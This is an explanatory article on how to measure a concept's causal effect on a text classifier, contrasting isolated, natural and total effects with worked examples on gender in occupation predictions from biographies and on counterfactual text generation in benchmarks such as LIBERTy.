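# Should a concept's effect on a language model include the attributes that change with it?

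## Concepts, correlated attributes and two ways to intervene on a model

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a probability for each label on a fixed list. Many classifiers are now language models, neural networks that have learned the patterns of language from large amounts of text. Users often want to know how much a classifier's output depends on an attribute a reader would notice, such as the topic, the tone or the gender of the person described. But attributes of real text rarely vary one at a time, so the answer depends on what else changes with the attribute.

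Suppose a classifier predicts people's occupations from their short professional biographies, and a recruiting firm asks how much a person's gender matters to the prediction. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built such classifiers in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and left out the first sentence of each because it names the occupation the classifiers had to predict. Their example is an invented nurse called Nancy Lee. Without the first sentence, her biography says that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

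The obvious test is to replace "she" with "he" and "Nancy" with a man's name, and see whether the prediction changes. This leaves the university, the honours and the work with diabetes patients unchanged, but biographies of real men and women differ in those things too. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", a second classifier could still predict the subject's gender better than chance, even on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The researchers suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may specialise differently within an occupation.

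So there are two questions one could put to the classifier. One is which occupation it would predict if this biography had used the pronouns of the other gender. The other is which occupation it would predict if the subject had been of the other gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues answer the first, call the second "arguably more interesting", and say that nobody can answer it without also changing the other factors that correlate with gender. (Their data record gender as binary, on the evidence of pronouns. They acknowledge that this leaves some people out, and the example inherits the limitation.)

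### Concepts and correlates

In this literature, a concept is a human-interpretable attribute that a text expresses, such as gender in the biography example. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) stress in *CausaLM* that a concept is a larger unit than a word. They point out that if a politician's name is deleted from a news article, a classifier can probably still identify the politician from the topics and the other people mentioned. Biographies likewise indicate gender through more than pronouns. After the pronouns were removed, "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the words that indicated gender most strongly.

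A correlate of a concept is another attribute of the text whose frequency differs with the concept's value. If biographies of female nurses mention patient support more often than those of male nurses, patient support is a correlate of gender. It is not always clear whether an attribute is part of the concept or a correlate of it. "Husband" might count as an expression of the subject's gender, or as a separate fact about marriage that correlates with gender. Swapping only the pronouns, so that "her husband" becomes "his husband", treats "husband" as a correlate, whether or not that was intended.

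### A causal graph for a biography

Deciding what should change when gender changes requires an explanation of why other attributes correlate with gender. The usual tool is a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) explains that an arrow only allows for a direct influence, while a missing arrow asserts that there is none, so the missing arrows are the graph's strong claims.

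One path through the graph for Nancy Lee's biography might run

$$\text{gender} \rightarrow \text{specialism} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{predicted occupation}$$

with a second arrow straight from gender to the text, for the pronouns. Specialism here is a mediator, a correlate that the concept causes. The arrow from gender to specialism might stand for the advice a student received, or for which hospital departments were willing to hire her. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use a graph with this shape for job applications. In it, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience.

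An attribute can also be correlated with gender without being an effect of it. If half the biographies come from the website of a surgeons' society with mostly male members and a house style that lists fellowships, and the other half come from a site with mostly female members and a chattier style, the website is a shared cause, or confounder. It influences the style of the text, and it influences the gender of the subject by affecting whose biography ends up in the collection. Feder, Keith and colleagues describe a medical version, in which the hospital affects both how common a diagnosis is and how doctors write their notes, so a classifier may come to rely on boilerplate as a sign of disease.

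A causal graph becomes a structural causal model once each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for every influence not in the graph. For specialism, this might include a good teacher, a sick parent or chance, which is why two women with the same schooling can end up in different specialisms.

### Setting a concept and observing it

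The simplest way to measure the effect of gender would be to subtract the classifier's average output on men's biographies from its average output on women's. This compares texts in which gender happened to differ, whereas an intervention sets gender from outside. *Causal Models*, a chapter of the textbook Integrated Inferences, makes the same distinction between a controlled change in a variable and a naturally arising difference in it. In the notation of the do-operator, $do(C=c)$ means that someone has set the concept $C$ to the value $c$, while conditioning on $C=c$ means only that $C$ was observed to have that value.

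In the graph, intervening on a variable means removing every arrow that points into it, as Hitchcock (2018) describes in *Supplement to Causal Models*. For example, if we set the subject's gender by a coin toss, the website no longer affects it.

As an invented example, suppose the two websites contribute equally many biographies, and that 80% of the subjects on the surgeons' site are men, compared with 20% on the other. Suppose also that the classifier responds only to style, and gives "surgeon" an average probability of 0.6 on the first site and 0.2 on the second, whatever the subject's gender. The average is then $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$ for men and $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ for women, so the observed gap is 0.24. If we set gender by coin toss and leave the websites unchanged, both averages become $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, and the gap disappears.

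The do-operator deletes only the arrows into gender. Arrows out of gender, such as the one to specialism, remain, so setting a subject's gender may still change their specialism. The do-operator by itself therefore removes the influence of shared causes but does not stop mediators from changing.

It is also in doubt whether one can intervene on such attributes at all. Feder, Keith and colleagues report that critics question whether it is legitimate to treat race, for example, as a variable that somebody could set, and that one proposal is to work with observable stand-ins such as names. This doubt doesn't apply to a pronoun swap, since anyone can type "he" for "she", but it is harder to dismiss for the question about Nancy Lee having been a man.

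### Editing the text or editing the hidden state

So far the intervention has happened before the classifier does anything, but a neural classifier works in stages, and one can also intervene between them. The recurrent network in *Bias in Bios*, a simpler design than current language models, first replaces each word with a vector of numbers. It then processes the biography forwards and backwards and computes a new vector for each word that takes the surrounding words into account. A weighted sum of these gives a single vector for the whole biography, and a last layer turns that vector into 28 probabilities. The vectors between the text and the output are called hidden states, or representations. Language models have them too, but compute them differently.

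An input-level intervention changes the text and runs the model as usual. A person or program writes a counterfactual text, which is the biography as it would have been had the concept taken another value. A representation-level intervention leaves the text as it is and changes the hidden state. In the notation of *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), an encoder turns a text $s$ into a vector $\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{enc}(s)$, and a function maps $\mathbf{h}$ to an altered vector $\mathbf{h}'$. The rest of the model continues from $\mathbf{h}'$. Some of these functions move the vector towards those of texts with the other concept value. Others erase the concept, so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict it from the vector.

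*CausaLM* has a figure that shows the two interventions alongside the ordinary process. Feder, Oved and colleagues chose to intervene on the hidden state because counterfactual text is often hard to write. Even a person would find it hard to replace one politician in an article with another and keep everything else the same, since the choice of politician shaped the topics and the adjectives.

Edits to text are easier to check than edits to a model's representations. Anyone can compare two versions of a biography and see that Lehigh University is still there, but nobody can check a list of several hundred numbers that way. Avitan and colleagues describe the aim of representation edits as changing the concept while keeping the rest of the representation as similar as possible. Similarity here means a small distance between vectors, which does not obviously mean the same college and the same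 career. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which gender edits to hidden states also changed the subject's profession. Avitan and colleagues provide a way to turn the altered vector back into text so that people can see what changed.

### The causal concept effect

The standard measure comes from research on image classifiers. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, were concerned with cases like a classifier for bicycles whose training pictures mostly show cars as well. A method that looks only at correlations may report that the classifier depends on cars, even if editing the cars out would leave its output unchanged. They defined the causal concept effect as the mean output when one sets the concept to one value, minus the mean output when one sets it to the other. For a text $X$,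 a classifier $f$ and a change of the concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c')\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and the subscript $g$ refers to the process that generates the texts. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect, where the concept is the treatment.

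An average can hide a good deal. If a change of gender raises the probability of "nurse" by 0.2 for half the biographies and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the causal concept effect on "nurse" is zero, although gender moved every single prediction. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore work with an individual version, which starts from one actual text $x_u$ and the state of affairs $u$ that gave rise to it:

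$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_u, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)\right] - f(x_u).$$

For Nancy Lee, $u$ is the background from which her biography came. We hold that background fixed, set her gender to male, and compare the classifier's output on the resulting text with its output on the original. We can directly observe only the output on the original. In practice, researchers obtain a counterfactual text and subtract one output from the other. To get the causal concept effect, they average the differences over many such pairs.

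The classifier outputs a probability for each occupation, so the effect is a list of differences, one per occupation. If "nurse" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, "surgeon" rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other probabilities stay the same, the differences are −0.2, +0.2 and zeros. *CausaLM* adds up their absolute values, which gives 0.4 here. This total makes it easy to rank concepts, but it leaves out the direction of each change, which a recruiting firm would presumably want to know.

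None of this settles what $g$ is, and Goyal and colleagues say that the effect depends on it. For pictures of streets, $g$ could be the whole complicated process that puts cars and bicycles in front of a camera, or it could be pasting a fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. They assume in their equations that one concept can be changed without changing the others. Their ideal test of the concept "male" in a classifier for doctors is to replace the male doctors with female doctors in the same clothes and positions. Abraham and colleagues similarly asked people to rewrite a restaurant review as it would have read if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same.

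Toker and colleagues also write the effect with $do(C=c')$ and $do(C=c)$, and cite Goyal and colleagues for it, but their $g$ works differently. They set the concept in an explicit structural causal model, keep the noise fixed, recompute every variable that depends on the concept, and only then have a language model write the text. Changing an applicant's gender this way can change the education and work experience in the new version as well as the pronouns. Both readings are legitimate uses of the notation. Nancy Lee's male counterpart has her exact career under the first reading and the career that the causal model assigns to a man of her background under the second, and a classifier may well treat those two men differently.

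A person who edits a text to change one concept also has to decide which correlated attributes to change. Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" plainly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the editor thinks the place affected the text's content or only its spelling. The choice is harder to see in a hidden-state edit, because nobody writes down which attributes the new vector should keep.

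"The effect of gender on the classifier" can thus refer to at least three different numbers, and people who report one do not always say which. When the recruiting firm asks how much gender matters, should the answer include the influence of the specialisms, colleges and career histories that differ between men's and women's biographies, or only the effect that remains when those stay the same?

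## Three numbers that can all be called the effect of a concept

The possible answers are easiest to compare in a model small enough to work out by hand. The one used here is invented. Each biography in it has just two attributes. The concept $Z$ is 1 if the subject is a woman and 0 if the subject is a man, and the pronouns always show which. The correlate $W$ is 1 if the biography mentions patient support and 0 if it does not. Half of the subjects are women, and patient support appears in 80% of the women's biographies and 20% of the men's:

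$$P(Z=1)=0.5,\qquad P(W=1\mid Z=1)=0.8,\qquad P(W=1\mid Z=0)=0.2.$$

The classifier computes a score for the occupation "nurse" by adding points:

$$f = aZ + bW.$$

The classifier adds $a$ points for female pronouns and $b$ points for patient support. (The score is not a probability, so it can be negative or greater than 1.) Someone auditing a real classifier would not know $a$ and $b$, but we do, so we can check what each measure picks up. Real classifiers also respond to many correlates rather than one, their scores are rarely a plain sum, and the weight they put on one attribute often depends on the others. Some, but not all, of the results below still hold with these complications.

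### The isolated effect

One way to measure the effect of gender is to give the men's and women's biographies the same mix of everything else and compare the average scores. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call this the isolated effect. They divide a text into the attribute under study and the rest, choose a distribution for the rest, and use the same distribution whether or not the attribute is present. They study human readers, for example what makes people perceive a passage as hateful, but the definition works equally well for a classifier.

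In the small model the rest of the text is just $W$. If a share $p$ of the biographies in both groups mentions patient support, the women average $a + pb$ and the men average $pb$, so

$$\text{isolated effect} = (a + pb) - pb = a.$$

The share $p$ cancels. For the distribution, Lin and colleagues suggest using either the mix in the whole collection ($p=0.5$ here) or the mix among the texts that have the attribute ($p=0.8$), and both give $a$. Swapping the pronouns in every biography also gives $a$, because the swap leaves any text about patient support unchanged.

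The cancellation requires female pronouns to add the same number of points with and without patient support. Even for our classifier, this can fail once it converts its scores into probabilities. With $a=1$, $b=2$ and the logistic function, female pronouns raise the probability of "nurse" from 0.50 to 0.73 in a biography without patient support, but only from 0.88 to 0.95 in one with it. The average gain therefore depends on $p$.

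### The natural effect

Two years earlier, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, had defined a different quantity, the natural effect, in which each group of texts keeps the other attributes it normally has. Their example is optimism, which tends to occur together with positive emotion, so that the natural effect of optimism on a reader includes part of the effect of positive emotion. For the biographies, the natural effect is the plain difference between the women's average score and the men's:

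$$\text{natural effect} = (a + 0.8b) - 0.2b = a + 0.6b.$$

The 0.6 is the difference between 80% and 20%, so it depends on the collection of biographies and not on the classifier. If the firm ran the same classifier on a collection where patient support appeared in 55% of women's biographies and 45% of men's, the natural effect would be $a + 0.1b$, even though the classifier would treat every biography exactly as before. Lin and colleagues developed a method to address this sort of change by carrying an effect measured on one body of text over to another. They report that effects in their study of hate speech on social media differed significantly between sources.

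They call the natural effect causal, and in one sense it is. In the data they have in mind, each reader gets a text at random, so a difference in average response between two groups of texts must come from the texts. The cause is getting a text from one group instead of the other. Random assignment doesn't show whether the attribute that defines the groups is what made their texts differ.

### The total effect depends on the causal graph

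The total effect is the causal concept effect of gender when everything that gender causes is free to respond. In the small model this is

$$\text{total effect} = a + bm,\qquad m = P(W=1\mid do(Z=1)) - P(W=1\mid do(Z=0)).$$

The number $m$ is how much setting the subject's gender changes the frequency of patient support. We can't calculate it from the percentages, because several explanations fit them exactly.

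Gender may influence specialism, as in the graph for Nancy Lee's biography. We can simulate this by choosing each subject's gender with a coin toss, then assigning patient support with probability 0.8 to women and 0.2 to men. Setting the gender replaces the coin toss but doesn't change how we assign patient support. Patient support therefore appears in 80% of the biographies when we set everyone to female and in 20% when we set everyone to male, so $m=0.6$ and the total effect is $a+0.6b$.

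The arrow may also run from the correlate to the concept. This is hard to imagine for gender, but *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model predicts how full a hotel will be from the temperature and the season. Let $Z$ stand for warm weather and $W$ for summer. If half the days are summer days and the weather matches the season with probability 0.8, the percentages are the same as before. But setting the weather doesn't change the season, so half the days are summer days whether or not we make them warm. Therefore $m=0$ and the total effect is $a$.

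The two websites from earlier are an example of a shared cause. Each has half of the biographies. On one site, 90% of the subjects are women and 87.5% of the biographies mention patient support, whatever the subject's gender. On the other, the figures are 10% and 12.5%. Patient support then appears in $0.9\times0.875+0.1\times0.125=0.8$ of the women's biographies and $0.1\times0.875+0.9\times0.125=0.2$ of the men's. Setting a subject's gender does not change the websites, so again $m=0$ and the total effect is $a$.

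All of these set-ups produce the same data. Both attributes are present in 40% of cases, both are absent in 40%, and each occurs without the other in 10%. More biographies would give more precise estimates of those percentages but would not show which set-up produced them.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, draws several causal graphs that could have generated the same correlations among birth weight, current weight and blood pressure. If birth weight influences current weight, comparing people with high and low birth weight, without holding current weight fixed, gives the total effect on blood pressure. If current weight is instead on a path that runs through a shared cause, the comparison has to be between people of the same current weight. Arah argues that the knowledge needed to draw the graph comes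 from outside the data.

Knowing which attribute came first does not settle the matter either. Current weight comes after birth weight, but Arah points out that both may have a common cause, possibly a genetic one. Likewise, people choose a medical specialism long after birth, but the correlation between gender and specialism in a collection of biographies could still come from how two websites recruit their members.

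*Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (Ghassami, 2026) gives an example where the direction of causation is uncertain. People with more of certain industrial chemicals (PFAS) in their blood tend to have poorer kidney function. The chemicals may damage the kidneys, or poorly functioning kidneys may clear the chemicals more slowly. Ghassami notes that if kidney function comes before the exposure, none of the exposure's effect can pass through it, so the direct and total effects are the same. This is why the total effect was $a$ for the hotel and for the two websites.

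Mixtures are possible too. With several correlates, each contributes its own term:

$$\text{natural effect} = a + \sum_k b_k d_k,\qquad \text{total effect} = a + \sum_k b_k m_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the observed difference in the frequency of correlate $k$ and $m_k$ is the difference that an intervention would produce. Some correlates may be mediators and others not, and a single correlate may be partly one and partly the other.

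Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, had to make such decisions for a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender correlates with smiling. They think it unlikely that gender directly makes people smile. The correlation might come from social expectations that shape people's habits, in which case it is a causal effect with an unnamed mediator, or it might come from the selection of photographs. Because of the first possibility, they kept an arrow from gender to smiling in their causal graph. Age and gender also correlate in the photographs, but the researchers attributed that correlation to selection and left the arrow out. Anyone who disagrees with either judgement will calculate different total effects for the same classifier.

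If the correlates vary as they do in the data, the result is a causal effect of the concept only to the extent that they are mediators. One could object that if Nancy Lee had been a man, her biography would probably have been on the other website, so the website should change too. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes that the background conditions were different instead of overriding one of the causal model's equations. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) mentions the complaint that motivates this approach, that interventions rely on "small miracles". If we draw the new background at random from all those in which the subject is a man, patient support is as frequent as it is in men's biographies, and the average difference is $a+0.6b$ under every graph. So the natural effect does answer a counterfactual question, but the question is what else would have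 been different if gender had been, and that includes the website even though gender does not cause it.

### A clash of names

The word "natural" already had a technical meaning in causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which appeared online in 2013, deals with the problem that one can't isolate an indirect effect by holding variables constant, because no choice of variables to hold constant switches off the direct path. The solution is to let the mediator take the value it would have had under the other setting of the cause. With $Y_{z,W_{z'}}$ for the score when we set $Z$ to $z$ but give $W$ the value it would have had under $z'$, the definitions and their values in the small model, where $Z$ causes $W$, are

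$$\text{natural direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,W_0} - Y_{0,W_0}] = (a+0.2b) - 0.2b = a,$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,W_1} - Y_{0,W_0}] = 0.8b - 0.2b = 0.6b.$$

The natural direct effect therefore equals the isolated effect, and Lin and colleagues' "natural effect" equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A reader who takes "natural effect" as short for "natural direct effect" will get the wrong number.

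### The total effect for one person

The effects so far have been averages. For one person's biography, such as Nancy Lee's, even the graph and the percentages together do not determine the total effect. Suppose that gender does influence specialism, and that her biography mentions patient support. In the simulation above, patient support matched gender with probability 0.8, and hers matches. If we keep the noise fixed, as Toker and colleagues do, her male counterpart's must match too, so he has no patient support and the score falls by $a+b$.

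But a different mechanism gives the same percentages. Suppose 60% of people would go into patient support only if they were women, 20% would go into it whether they were women or men, and 20% wouldn't in either case. Nancy Lee works in patient support, so she can't be in the last group. She is in the first group with probability $0.6/0.8=0.75$, and otherwise she would also work in patient support if she were a man. Under this mechanism, her score falls by $a+0.75b$ on average. Both mechanisms give a total effect of $a+0.6b$ over the whole population.

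Bjøru and colleagues deal with this by calculating a range over all the mechanisms that fit their data. One of their classifiers labels faces as attractive or unattractive. For young women without makeup whom it had labeled unattractive, they estimated the probability that adding makeup would change the label. In their causal model, makeup also affects whether the nose looks pointed and whether the eyebrows look arched. When they let those attributes change with makeup, the probability was 0.410 under the mechanism they thought most reasonable, and between 0.401 and 0.442 across all the mechanisms that fit. When they changed makeup alone, it was 0.353.

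Here the uncertainty about the mechanism is smaller than the difference between including and excluding the correlates. But the figures are more a demonstration than a measurement, because a language model helped decide the direction of the arrows, and the researchers acknowledge that flaws in their generated faces may have affected the results.

### Three classifiers compared

The table gives the averages for three invented classifiers. Two score biographies for "nurse", and the third, with $b=-2$, scores them for "surgeon" and deducts points for patient support.

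| Classifier | Isolated effect | Natural effect | Total effect if gender causes specialism | Total effect if a shared cause explains the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=2$ | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| $a=0,\ b=2$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| $a=1,\ b=-2$ | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

For the classifier with $a=1$ and $b=2$, an auditor who swaps pronouns finds an isolated effect of 1 point, which is the difference in score between two people with otherwise identical biographies. An auditor who compares averages finds that women score 2.2 points higher, which is the gap the firm should expect if it uses the classifier on biographies like these. More than half of that gap comes from patient support. To say how much scores would change if people's gender were different and their careers changed as a result, the auditor also needs to know why gender and patient support are correlated.

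When $a=0$, the classifier does not use the pronouns, yet women still score 1.2 points higher on average. This gap should matter to a firm that cares who it shortlists. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier uses the pronouns, and deleting them would not change the scores. If gender influences specialism, then gender still affects the score through people's careers.

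Goyal and colleagues trained a real network of this kind to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and changing a bar's colour had no effect on its output. If the two kinds of bar are equally common and the network is always right, it classifies 90% of green bars and 10% of red bars as vertical. The natural effect of colour is therefore 0.8, while the isolated effect is 0.

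Goyal and colleagues also applied TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a concept. Its result is the share of examples for which a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. For colour, the result was 1.0, the highest possible, compared with 0 for a network they trained on bars with evenly balanced colours. They suspect that the correlation made the result misleading, but did not establish how.

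Heskes and colleagues treat the case $a=0$ algebraically. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. In one of their examples, a model uses the temperature but not the season to predict bicycle rentals. They give the season some of the credit because it influences the temperature. In the hotel example, the model uses the season but not the temperature, and they give the temperature no credit because changing it would not change the season. They criticise a common version of Shapley values that relies on observed correlations and so gives the unused input the same credit in both examples.

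The classifier with $a=1$ and $b=-2$ gives a woman 1 point more than a man with the same record. Women score −1 and men −2 if their biographies mention patient support, and women score 1 and men 0 if they don't. But 80% of women's biographies mention it, compared with 20% of men's, so women average $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times1=-0.6$ and men average $0.2\times(-2)+0.8\times0=-0.4$. An auditor who compared only the averages would report a slight bias against women, and one who swapped pronouns would report a larger bias in their favour.

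Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) call such a change of sign the reversal paradox in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, object to grouping Lord's paradox with the other two, but their disagreement does not affect the arithmetic here.

Arah explains that a change can raise the score in both groups and lower it overall only if it also changes the sizes of the groups. In the example with two websites, changing gender leaves the group sizes the same, so the total effect is 1 and the lower average for women comes from where their biographies appeared. If gender influences specialism, the group sizes change, because setting someone's gender to female makes them more likely to work in patient support and lose 2 points. The total effect is then −0.2,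 even though the classifier adds a point for female pronouns in every biography.

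## The case for letting correlated attributes change with the concept

A classifier receives only a text, and a person's gender may have influenced much of that text besides the pronouns. People who would let the correlated attributes change argue that if gender can affect the prediction only through the text, its effect should be the effect of the changes that would really occur in the text if the person's gender were different. A version of Nancy Lee's biography with only the pronouns changed may be unlike most biographies of male nurses, so the recruiting firm may learn little from the classifier's response about how male nurses will fare.

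Lin and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing the natural effect in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*. In their example, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and they think an effect of optimism without that emotion may be hard to interpret. One can write an optimistic sentence without positive emotion ("The prognosis is favourable"), but readers' responses to such sentences are a poor guide to how they respond to optimism as they usually encounter it.

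The natural effect is $\mu(P_1) - \mu(P_0)$, where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of texts with and without the attribute, and $\mu(P)$ is readers' average response to texts drawn from $P$.

### Carrying an effect to another collection of texts

Since the natural effect depends on the collection, researchers have to measure it again for each new one. With human readers this means another experiment in which people get texts at random. Lin and colleagues avoid the new experiment by reweighting the responses they already have. If $P^R$ is the source collection, where the experiment took place, and $P^T$ is the target, they estimate the average response in the target as

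$$\hat{\mu}(P^T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P^T(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\, Y_i(X_i),$$

where $Y_i(X_i)$ is reader $i$'s response to the text $X_i$. Texts that are common in the target and rare in the source count for more.

The two collections of biographies from the small model show how this works. Between the first and the second, the share of biographies that mention patient support falls from 80% to 55% for women and rises from 20% to 45% for men. If half the subjects are women in both, a woman's biography that mentions patient support gets the weight $0.55/0.8 = 0.6875$, and one that doesn't gets $0.45/0.2 = 2.25$. The women's weighted average is $a + 0.8 \times 0.6875\,b = a + 0.55b$, and the men's is $0.2 \times 2.25\,b = 0.45b$. The difference, $a + 0.1b$, is the natural effect in the second collection, calculated without scoring any of its biographies.

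Real texts have too many attributes for such a table, so the weights have to be calculated another way. One version of the method trains a classifier to tell which collection a text comes from. If the collections are equally large and the classifier's output makes a source text three times as likely to come from the target as from the source, that text gets a weight of three. Another version prompts GPT-3, an early large language model, with a description of each collection and compares the probabilities it assigns to the text.

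To test the method, Lin and colleagues needed target texts with known responses. In the first test, the source texts were Amazon reviews of musical instruments, the target texts were reviews of office supplies, and the response was helpful votes. The second test used EmoBank, a set of sentences that people rated for positivity, with mostly positive writing as the source and mostly negative writing as the target. In the last test, the source was Reddit and the target was Gab, a site where users sometimes go after other platforms block them. The response was whether a reader judged a comment to be hate speech. As a baseline, they trained a model to predict responses on the source texts and averaged its predictions for the target texts. The table gives the error in the estimated average response, in standard deviations of the target responses.

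| Method | Amazon | EmoBank | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Weights from a classifier | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
| Weights from GPT-3 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

Amazon is a best case because the researchers generated the helpful votes from the reviews' attributes. On EmoBank, the classifier's weights barely improved on the baseline, while GPT-3's weights did much better. But GPT-3's weights had the largest error on hate speech, where they varied so widely that the estimate was unstable.

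On Reddit, internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on whether readers found a comment hateful. When Lin and colleagues reweighted the Reddit data to resemble Gab, all three made comments seem less hateful. Function words, such as articles and pronouns, also had no significant effect on Reddit, but they made comments seem more hateful after the reweighting. Lin and colleagues report that these shifts agree with effects measured directly on Gab, and they conclude that an automatic moderation system would probably need to consider different features of language on each site.

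Articles and pronouns are unlikely to be hateful in themselves. The researchers counted the attribute as present if a comment contained at least one such word, so the comments without it were probably very short, and the effect may largely be due to comment length. The number can still describe Gab accurately, but it is weak evidence about the effect of function words themselves.

Auditors of a language model rarely need the reweighting, because they can have the model score as many texts from the new collection as they want. But the reason for preferring the natural effect still applies to models.

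### Rewriting a text from a causal model

The natural effect compares texts by different people, so it includes attributes that correlate with the concept through a shared cause, such as the website in the earlier example. Someone who wants to know what would have happened to the same applicant, had she been a man, needs a comparison that holds those attributes fixed. Toker and colleagues keep the person the same and change only the concept and what it causes. They built *LIBERTy* to test methods of explaining classifiers because they were dissatisfied with CEBaB, which uses restaurant reviews edited by hand. They argue that agreement with such edits shows how well a method imitates human editing, which may differ from how the change would come about.

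They begin with a causal graph over at least eight concepts, including the label the classifier must predict. Each concept has its own equation, usually with a noise term from a normal distribution. A program draws values for the concepts, causes before effects. It also draws a persona (a few facts about the invented author) and a template (usually an outline based on a real text). OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the text from the values, the persona and the template, but is not given the graph.

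Generating the counterfactual text takes three more steps. The first, abduction, recovers the noise behind the original text, which is easy here because the program recorded it. The second, action, sets the concept to its new value. In the third, prediction, the program uses the recorded noise to recompute every concept that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes a new text from the updated values and the same persona and template.

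A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. Otherwise, they point out, the two versions could tell entirely different stories for reasons that nobody recorded or could hold fixed. But at temperature zero the same concept values always produce the same text, usually a bland one, so the personas and templates supply the variety. In one published pair, both versions include an anecdote about an applicant in digital marketing who interrupted a family dinner to explain a testing strategy.

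### Three datasets

Toker and colleagues made a dataset of interviews between nurses and a human resources department. A classifier has to predict from each interview whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. The graph, adapted from an epidemiological study of nurses in Minnesota, includes gender, age, race, years of experience, type of licence, department and seniority. The test set has 1,317 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

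Another dataset imitates medical forum posts, using templates from 1,310 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for diagnoses. The classifier predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza from symptoms such as fever, weakness and sensitivity to light. The dataset has 932 test pairs. Here the label comes first in the graph, because the disease causes the symptoms.

These posts show how the two kinds of realism differ. Fever tends to occur with weakness in them because influenza makes both more likely, so the natural effect of fever includes part of the effect of weakness. But when the program gives a patient a fever by intervention, it changes only the fever and leaves the disease and the weakness as they were. Changing sensitivity to light, however, may also change headache, because the graph has an arrow from sensitivity to light to headache.

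The remaining dataset contains personal statements from job applicants, labelled "not recommended", "potential hire" or "recommended". Toker and colleagues derived 1,235 templates from 342 real statements and made 998 test pairs. They say they hypothesised the dependencies in the graph, drawing inspiration from US Bureau of Labor Statistics employment data.

### Changing an applicant's gender

In the graph for job applicants, gender has a single arrow, to education. Education then influences work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering, certificates and the quality label. The equations for education and quality are

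$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big),\qquad Q = \mathrm{round}\big(0.3\,(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q\big),$$

cut off at the lowest and highest level. $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, $A$ runs from 0 to 2 with age, and $R$ is a number from 0 to 3 for the applicant's race. $V$, $C$ and $W$ stand for volunteering, certificates and work experience. Gender does not appear in the equation for quality.

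The table shows the results of the published equations for an invented applicant, a 41-year-old white woman ($R=2$, $A=1$), first as she is and then as a man. Both cases use the same plausible set of noise values. $S$ is her socioeconomic status.

| Concept | Calculation | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | $0.4(2+1+G)+0.2$ | 1.4, bachelor's | 1.8, master's |
| Work experience | $0.5A+0.3E+0.5$ | 1.3, 6–10 years | 1.6, 11–25 years |
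| Socioeconomic status | $0.45E+0.25A+0.25$ | 0.95, medium | 1.4, medium |
| Volunteering | $0.2E+0.3S-0.35$ | 0.15, no | 0.35, no |
| Certificates | $0.15(E+W)$ | 0.3, no | 0.6, yes |
| Quality | $0.3(E+V+C+W)+0.1$ | 0.7, potential hire | 1.6, recommended |

A change of 0.4 in her education score moved her up a level, but a change of that size often leaves the level the same. If her noise term for education had been 0.4, she would have scored 1.6 as a woman and 2.0 as a man. Both scores mean a master's degree, and no other concept would have changed. Across the model's whole population, changing gender alters the level of education in about four in ten cases.

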